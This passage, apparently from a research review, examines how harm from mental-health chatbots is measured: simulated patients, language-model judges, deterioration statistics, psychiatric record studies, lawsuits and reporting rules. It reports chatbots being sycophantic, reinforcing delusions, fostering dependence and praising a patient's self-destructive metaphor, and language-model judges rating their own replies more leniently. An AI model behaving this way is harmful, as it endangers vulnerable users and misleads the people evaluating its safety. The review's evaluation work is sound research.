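Three practitioners also read transcripts of 12 TherapyProbe conversations. For 10 of the 12, they agreed on whether there was a problem. The detector had already found a failure in all 12, so the exercise can't show how often the practitioners would object to an ordinary conversation.

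None of these figures concerns the alliance, and *Interactive Agents* (2024) gives reason for caution about using language models to rate it. In that study, a language model read counselling transcripts and rated the alliance as an observer would. It scored conversations between two language models higher than real counselling sessions on goals (6.05 against 5.51), tasks (6.19 against 5.70) and the bond (5.95 against 5.81). The paper takes this as a sign of a stronger alliance. The gap on goals is nearly a full standard deviation, but it may only mean that the model gives higher scores when clients state their problem clearly and counsellors answer in tidy paragraphs. The researchers averaged three rounds of scoring, which reduces noise but would not remove such a bias.

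*CARE* has a better starting point, because it pairs counselling conversations with the clients' own alliance scores and experts' explanations. A model that predicts those scores well would be useful for sessions where nobody filled in a form. But it would also miss whatever the clients missed, so it might rate Tom's conversation about Marcus highly.

The criteria raters use matter as much as who the raters are. Suhas and colleagues tested four models on exercises from prolonged exposure, a trauma treatment in which patients deliberately revisit a painful memory. A panel of three language-model judges gave all four nearly perfect scores for acknowledging the patient's feelings. But at the highest severity, three of the four models scored only 0.22 to 0.33 out of 1 for therapeutic appropriateness. They calmed the patient down or gave crisis numbers when the treatment called for keeping the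 patient focused on the memory. A therapist in the room would be wrong to reply that way, but a chatbot that can't see who is typing arguably should be more cautious.

Professional ethics offers another standard. Steenstra and colleagues write that a reply can contain nothing forbidden and still harm a particular patient, citing Iftikhar, Xiao and colleagues' *How LLM Counselors Violate Ethical Standards in Mental Health Practice* (2025), among other work.

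### Does the simulated patient behave like a person?

Individual simulated messages look fairly realistic. The 27 doctors thought 44% of them read as genuine, another 36% were broadly plausible, and only 1% were clearly artificial. Steenstra and colleagues had whole first sessions read by nine people with knowledge of addiction treatment, who rated their realism at 3.77 out of 5 on average. One reader compared a patient's lines to "a dramatic Disney movie", and another described two AIs stuck in a loop, arguing through metaphors.

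Steenstra and colleagues also had the simulated patients fill in standard questionnaires. Patients described as more hopeless scored higher on a hopelessness scale, with a rank correlation of 0.97. This shows that the model follows its description, but not that a real hopeless person would react to a chatbot as the simulated patient does.

The booklet results show that the simulation exaggerates harm. Four of the 30 simulated patients who read the booklet died by suicide within four weeks, as many as with Character.AI. No ordinary alcohol clinic has one patient in eight die within a month. The booklet's readers also had about 16 bad outcomes each, or at least four a week. The model selected these from a list of ten kinds, and it seems to have selected them too often. The figures might still rank chatbots correctly if the exaggeration were the same for each, but they can't be used to estimate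 risk.

Simulated patients also keep talking when a real person might get bored, go to bed or call a relative. To check this, researchers could give a simulated patient the first half of a real conversation, with the user's permission, and compare its next messages with what the person wrote.

Researchers could also test whether simulated patients reproduce a result from real people. Kirk and colleagues found that warm chatbots increased attachment over a month but left mental health unchanged compared with cold ones. If the mental health of simulated versions of those participants got much worse with the warm chatbot, the simulation would overstate the harm. The trial recruited ordinary adults, so simulations of vulnerable patients would need a separate check.

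### Does the judge favour its own style?

Weilnhammer and colleagues checked whether models favour their own replies when acting as judge. Four of the tested models took turns as judge, and they rated their own replies as less concerning than other judges did. This matters for Claude Sonnet 4.5's result of two bad conversations out of 90, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 also scored the individual replies.

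The researchers' main defence is a second test in which GPT-5 both played the user and judged the conversation. The average concern scores were:

| Chatbot tested | Claude plays the user and judges | GPT-5 plays the user and judges |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.02 | 1.90 |
| GPT-5 | 3.02 | – |

The paper compares 1.90 with 3.02 and concludes that Claude's lead is not due to related models playing the user and judging. Those figures come from different tests, so the comparison is incomplete without the missing fourth figure, GPT-5's score in its own test. If that score were 1.5, GPT-5 would look safer than Claude in that test.

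Other evidence supports the ranking more strongly. GPT-5.2 rescored all the original conversations, and its overall risk scores correlated at 0.91 with those of Claude Opus 4.5, the judge for whole conversations. Judges also showed no general sign of favouring models from their own company. Favouritism is therefore unlikely to explain all of Claude's lead, though both judges scored the same conversations, in which Claude wrote the user messages.

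Steenstra and colleagues' study has a similar weakness. Given the same therapy instructions, Gemini had fewer bad outcomes than ChatGPT, but a Gemini model also simulated the patients. The researchers acknowledge that models may interact better with models from the same family. They could test this by having ChatGPT simulate the same 15 patients.

Another check would be to rewrite one chatbot's replies in another's style, keeping the advice the same, and see whether the scores change. The test should also include human counsellors' replies, because a judge that marks counsellors down for short, plain sentences is rating their prose.

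### Does a bad transcript mean a harmed person?

Each of these studies ends with a transcript or a simulated outcome, and getting from there to real people takes several more steps:

share of users harmed = share who resemble the profile × chance that their conversation goes badly × chance that a bad conversation harms them

Suppose that 2% of users resemble one of Weilnhammer and colleagues' profiles and that 64% of them have a seriously concerning conversation. If one in ten of those conversations does harm, about 0.13% of all users are harmed. If one in a hundred does, about 0.013% are. The simulation informs only the 64% figure, which comes from simulated users who were trying to make the chatbot fail.

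The deployed product may also behave differently from the tested model. Weilnhammer and colleagues tested the models without the companies' own instructions, extra safety filters or memory of earlier chats. Filters could make the product safer, while memory could let a pattern like Tom's continue for months.

Steenstra and colleagues argue that for some decisions it hardly matters how realistic a simulated patient is. In one of their conversations, a simulated patient compared his mind to a torture machine, and Character.AI's Psychologist chatbot called this an excellent metaphor and developed it further. They consider this enough to keep a chatbot off the market, because it can respond the same way to a real patient.

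A simulation can reveal a dangerous capability, but passing one doesn't prove a chatbot safe. A determined search will probably find some terrible conversation with any chatbot, so a regulator would need to fix the number of attempts and compare products on the same simulated patients.

To find out whether the scores predict effects on users' lives, researchers would have to collect transcripts from consenting users and follow up with them over time. If people whose conversations resembled Tom's saw less of their friends three months later than similar users did, a judge's score of 8 would be a useful warning.

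## Counting deterioration, adverse events and rare severe harm

Researchers can tell whether a worrying conversation harmed a user only by recording what happened to that user afterwards. Psychotherapy researchers count the clients whose symptoms clearly worsen and log unwanted events during treatment. Some also ask clients directly about bad effects, which is the method most likely to detect dependence.

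### Worsening that noise can't explain

A rise of about 5.7 points on the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire is as hard to put down to noise as a fall of that size. Researchers call such a rise reliable deterioration. To test one person, they rearrange the formula behind that threshold into the reliable change index:

RCI = (end score − start score) / (SD × √(2(1 − α)))

On a scale where higher scores are worse, an index above 1.96 counts as reliable worsening. With the standard deviation of 5.7 and alpha of 0.87 from Kuta and colleagues' trial, a man whose score rises from 9 to 15 has an index of 6 / (5.7 × √0.26) = 2.06, so he counts as reliably worse. If his score had risen only to 14, the index would be 1.72 and he would count as unchanged.

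About 2.5% of people whose depression hasn't changed will be counted as deteriorated by chance, or two to three people in a group of 106. A count of deteriorated users therefore means little without a comparison group. The index also misses worsening among the most depressed, because someone who starts at 22 can't rise by six points on a scale that ends at 27. People who quit because they felt worse often have no end score.

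Psychotherapy researchers commonly estimate that 5 to 10% of clients deteriorate. A trial needs about 430 people in each group to have an 80% chance of telling a rate of 5% from one of 10%, roughly four times the number who used Therabot in its trial.

Tom, whose score fell from 14 to 8 as he withdrew from his friends, would count as reliably improved.

### Event logs and the Negative Effects Questionnaire

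An adverse event is an unwanted health event during a study, whether or not the treatment caused it. It counts as serious if, for example, the person dies, goes into hospital or is left disabled. Researchers log the event first and judge the cause later, so that a team convinced its chatbot is harmless can't leave out a hospital admission. Staff will hear about fewer events if they wait for participants to report them than if they ask everyone the same questions every week.

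Event logs suit harms that happen on a particular date. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, a paper on chatbot safety, lists compulsive use, disrupted sleep and social withdrawal among the less obvious harms. Tom couldn't name the day he lost touch with his friends, so he would have no event to report.

The Negative Effects Questionnaire, which Alexander Rozental and colleagues published in 2016, asks clients directly about 32 possible negative effects of psychological treatment. For each effect they experienced, clients rate how badly it affected them and say whether they think the treatment or something else caused it. The items fall into six groups: symptoms, quality of treatment, dependency, stigma, hopelessness and failure.

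Clients can use the items to report either excessive dependence or a weak bond with the therapist. Two items cover dependence, one on the treatment and one on the therapist. Others cover the relationship, such as not understanding the therapist or not having formed a closer relationship with them.

The questionnaire would need some rewording for a chatbot, because "therapist" and "treatment" may be the same program. It also relies on people recognising the problem. Tom might deny being dependent, or agree but say it hasn't affected him badly. The questionnaire has no item about seeing less of friends.

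### What chatbot studies have recorded

Few studies of generative therapy chatbots have looked for harm systematically. *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* (Olisaeloka, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 21 studies, with a search that ended in July 2025. Only two reported a formal process for monitoring adverse events, and none defined the term.

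Those two studies also counted different things. The trial of generative Woebot documented four incidents, one of them a message about being hungover, and no serious harm. For Therabot, the review counts 13 occasions when staff corrected an inappropriate reply. A corrected reply is a fault in the product but may not have affected anyone's health, so it would make no sense to add the two counts together.

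Some of the 21 studies also excluded the people most likely to be harmed. Five excluded people for suicidal thoughts, and the Therabot trial excluded people with severe depression, mania or psychosis as well. Another study excluded anyone already in therapy or on psychiatric medication. These precautions are sensible, but people in any of these groups can use ChatGPT.

Safety reporting is hardly better for older chatbots. *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots*, a 2025 review, summarises 14 studies in a table that marks safety as "not reported" for 13 of them. The entry for the other, Therabot, mentions only a crisis-detection protocol, which is a precaution, not a safety result. The table isn't fully reliable, since it also marks the alliance as "not reported" for the Fido trial, which measured it. Even if the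 table missed a few safety results too, most of these studies evidently reported little about harm.

One of the 14, a study of the chatbot Limbic Care in the English health service, found that reliable improvement was 21 percentage points more common with the chatbot. The same formula and scores could be used to calculate the share of participants who reliably deteriorated, but the table does not include this share for any study. The Negative Effects Questionnaire is also not among the outcome measures. Olisaeloka and colleagues found no study that used a validated instrument for harms specific to generative AI.

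### Why zero events proves little

Suppose that a trial with 106 chatbot users, the size of the Therabot group, had recorded no cases of some serious harm. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no cases among n people is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that would still produce a clean result at least 5% of the time is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

For 106 people, that comes to 2.8%. The trial's results would be compatible with any rate of serious harm from zero to one user in 36.

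That assumes the researchers would have noticed every case. If they would have noticed only one in four, the upper limit rises to about 11%.

The sum also works the other way. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a harm that affects 0.15% of users (the share that OpenAI estimates show heightened emotional attachment in a given week), researchers need

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0015) ≈ 2,000

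A trial with 106 users would record no cases of such a harm about 85% of the time. Even if one case occurred, it would not show that the chatbot caused the harm. If 0.15% of people suffered the harm without a chatbot and 0.30% with one, a trial would need about 15,600 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Combining trials helps somewhat. The ten trials that Yuan and colleagues pooled had 1,301 participants. If half used a chatbot and none came to harm, the upper limit on the rate of harm would fall to about 0.46%. But trials can only be combined this way if they all measured the same harm, and most apparently didn't measure any.

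### How the largest review grades the evidence

Diel and colleagues list 22 kinds of harm, but the list comes from only 32 of their 119 articles. Those 32 are essays, editorials and other works without new data. Privacy problems appear in 13 of them, false information and bias in 12 each, and sycophancy and emotional dependence in nine each. Damage to a patient's relationship with a human therapist and the sudden loss of a service appear in one each. These counts reflect what worried the writers, so a harm mentioned in one article could be more common than a harm mentioned in 13.

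For the rest of the evidence, the review classified articles by study design:

| Topic | Articles | Most common design | Experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harms in general | 32 | Conceptual (all 32) | 0 |
| Use for mental health support | 29 | Tests with prepared queries (18) | 1 |
| Relying on chatbots for thinking | 15 | Correlational (5) | 3 |
| Dependence | 36 | One-off correlational (19) | 1 |
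| Psychosis | 7 | Conceptual (6) | 0 |

(For the middle three topics, the review's counts by design add up to more than the number of articles, so some articles evidently count twice.)

Diel and colleagues find the best evidence for harm to thinking skills, where a few experiments support the correlations. They consider the frequency and impact of the other harms unclear because of limits in the common study designs. Tests with prepared queries can show that a chatbot will give a bad reply, but not how often real users get one or whether they ignore it. Interviews show that some users feel harmed but not how many, and correlations don't establish which way the causation runs.

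The grading covers only study design. Diel and colleagues did not assess the quality of individual studies, and they included preprints. They also left out research on benefits, so the review can't show whether chatbots do more harm than good. They state in the limitations section that the search found no randomised trials, although they describe the OpenAI and MIT trial in the review. The search ended in November 2025, before the trial in which people gave up AI assistants for two weeks, so its evidence on dependence is somewhat dated.

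### What a single case can show

The press uses "AI psychosis" for delusions or other psychotic symptoms that appear or get worse while someone is using a chatbot. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how psychiatric patients use language models, points out that it isn't an established diagnosis. The review says the reports so far can suggest how a chatbot might reinforce a delusion, but can't establish that it causes or worsens psychosis.

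Case reports are most useful for showing the order of events. Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025), in *You're Not Crazy*, describe a patient who developed psychosis for the first time while using a chatbot. Palaniyappan and Krishnadas's *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (2026) describes a 19-year-old man who already believed that online media were sending him coded messages when he entered treatment. His parents reported growing secrecy only after six weeks of medication with limited benefit, and he went on to spend most evenings alone with an AI. The chatbot can't have started his illness, though it might have helped to keep it going.

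Many cases have several possible causes. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* treats the chatbot as one of several interacting factors rather than the primary cause. Nobody can observe what would have happened to the patient without the chatbot, so it is hard to tell how much difference it made.

Collecting more cases doesn't remove this problem, and it can add bias if the cases come from the media. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* summarises a review of 36 media-reported cases, most of them male. Reports of severe outcomes disproportionately concerned adolescents. Teenagers may be at greater risk, but newspapers are also more likely to cover a 16-year-old's death than a 50-year-old's.

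### Searching medical records

Unlike case reports, health records have a denominator. On 7 October 2026, *JAMA Psychiatry* published a study of records from Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, where clinicians had noticed more patients arriving with delusions related to AI. The study's preprint, *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, describes how the researchers searched the records for words such as "ChatGPT" and "AI", kept patients whose main diagnosis included psychosis, and had three people read the notes. Of the 73 patients who remained, they classified 28 as having AI psychosis and 17 as having had neutral interactions with AI. The other 28 had delusions about AI but no recorded use of a chatbot.

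A Danish team did a similar study in the psychiatric services of the Central Denmark Region, but looked for any worsening of a patient's mental illness. PsyPost's *AI and mental health* reports that the search allowed for misspellings such as "ChatGBT" and found 181 notes on 126 patients, which two researchers read independently.

| | Vanderbilt | Central Denmark |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in the records | 215,712 | Nearly 54,000 |
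| Patients apparently harmed | 28 (0.013%) | 38 (about 0.07%) |
| Of these, with psychosis or worsened delusions | 28 (0.013%) | 11 (about 0.02%) |

The overall rates differ fivefold, mainly because the Danish team also counted harms such as suicidal thoughts and eating disorders. The difference for delusions and psychosis alone is small enough to be due to chance.

Such low rates help explain why clinicians disagree about whether there is a problem. The psychiatrist John Torous, one of Diel's co-authors, said in Harvard Gazette's *What to make of AI psychosis* (2026) that he had expected a wave of such patients but never saw one. At Vanderbilt's rate, a clinic with 1,000 patients would have about a one in eight chance of seeing a single case.

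The true rates are probably higher. In Aarhus University's *New research*, Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the Danish study, calls its cases the tip of the iceberg, since it could find only those that staff had written down. Only one in six of the Belgian students in treatment had told their therapist about the chatbot. If Vanderbilt's patients were as reticent, the 28 cases found there would imply a total of about 168, or 0.08% of patients. The denominator also includes patients who never used a chatbot, so the rate among users must be higher.

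The chatbot's contribution is harder to establish. Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026) reports that the chatbot made existing symptoms worse in 64% of the Vanderbilt cases and was the object of the delusion in 21%. That leaves four of the 28 patients, so the raters could have judged that a chatbot set off new symptoms in at most four. They worked from clinical notes and used a rating system that nobody has validated clinically.

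In the study, 61% of the patients with AI psychosis were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 29% of those who had delusions about AI but no recorded AI use. Julia Sheffield, one of the investigators, thinks people at that stage are vulnerable because they are eager for answers about what is happening to them. This is plausible, but it also means that early psychosis may lead people to use chatbots. Diel and colleagues cite evidence that people in a first episode often put questions about their delusions to search engines, so some of these patients might have become just as ill using Google instead of a chatbot.

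The Vanderbilt researchers also point out that 24 of the 28 cases came after OpenAI released GPT-4o, a notably sycophantic model, in May 2024. If cases had been spread evenly over the study period, about 16 would have fallen after that date. But chatbot use and clinicians' awareness of it were both growing, which would produce the same pattern. "ChatGPT" was the matching keyword for only 15 of the 28 patients, so the search terms don't show that the other 13 used an OpenAI model.

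Also in October, Dupré (2026), in *The AI Chatbots That Tech Companies Are Aggressively Pushing*, reported on a paper linking emotional relationships with chatbots to addiction-like attachment, worse symptoms and suicidal acts. The full headline credits new research for the claim that chatbots "appear to be causing" serious harm. But the paper draws on existing studies that left the question of cause open, so it can't settle that question.

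Neither record study set out to count severe dependence, and a search of psychiatric notes would miss Tom, who isn't a patient. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review of research on companionship with chatbots, describes dependency-like use as documented in some groups of users but not yet measured as an effect on the population. Clinicians could improve the records by asking every patient about chatbots. The report on substance-induced psychosis suggests asking which ones they use, how often, for what, and with what effect on work and relationships. Researchers could then compare users with non-users in the same clinic, instead of finding only patients whose chatbot use had alarmed someone.

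### Suicides and lawsuits

Several families have sued chatbot companies after a suicide. Diel and colleagues treat these complaints as allegations that no court has ruled on, not as evidence of how common such deaths are or what caused them.

With so many users, some deaths will follow chatbot conversations by coincidence. The world's suicide rate is roughly 9 per 100,000 people a year. At that rate, about 72,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users would die by suicide every year even if the chatbot affected nobody, and many of them would have used it in their last week. A user's death is therefore weak evidence against the chatbot, and the content of the conversations matters much more.

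Lawsuits can be valuable because a court can order a company to hand over complete conversations and internal documents that researchers seldom see. Researchers might learn from a log that a chatbot discouraged someone from confiding in his parents, or that it gave him a helpline number 20 times. The complaint is a poor substitute for these records because the family's lawyers choose which messages to quote, and a settlement can end the case before anyone tests that evidence. A verdict could establish that a product can contribute to a suicide, which is reason enough to change the product, but it couldn't establish how often this happens because it would concern only one death.

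### What companies have to report

In the United States, makers of medical devices must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Software is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat a condition. A therapy chatbot may meet that definition, while companion and general-purpose chatbots usually don't, whatever people use them for.

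The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee discussed generative AI for mental health in November 2025. According to Olisaeloka and colleagues, its recommendations emphasised monitoring products after they go on sale, defining adverse events specific to AI, and giving users in a crisis a way to reach a human. The committee only advises the agency, so its recommendations don't require companies to record anything.

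Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) also starts from the maker's intended purpose. Under rules in force in Great Britain since June 2025, manufacturers must monitor their devices in use and report serious incidents, such as a death or a serious deterioration in someone's health. Olisaeloka and colleagues think the agency's guidance on digital mental health needs adapting for programs that talk to patients without a clinician. They also note that, under guidance from the World Health Organization and the British government, chatbots should avoid interactions that promote dependency. That guidance comes closest to addressing relational harm, but it sets a standard for the chatbot's conduct and doesn't require anyone to count dependent users.

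California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, applies whether or not a product is a medical device. As enacted in October 2025, it requires operators to file annual reports starting in July 2027. The reports must state how many times the operator referred users to a crisis service and describe its procedures for dealing with suicidal thoughts.

The number of referrals will be hard to interpret, because a company will report many if it shows a helpline number whenever a user mentions feeling low, and few if its chatbot misses most hints of suicide. The count also doesn't include what happened to the users. The law requires operators to remind users they know to be minors at least every three hours to take a break. This might limit heavy use, but operators don't have to report how many minors keep chatting after a reminder.

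None of these duties would require a report about Tom, because he hasn't died, been injured or needed a helpline, and his chatbot hasn't malfunctioned. The definitions that the FDA's advisers want could cover him if they included trying and failing to cut down, or losing touch with people the user once saw every week. A company could ask about both in two questions, but it would have to ask people who had deleted the app as well as current users.
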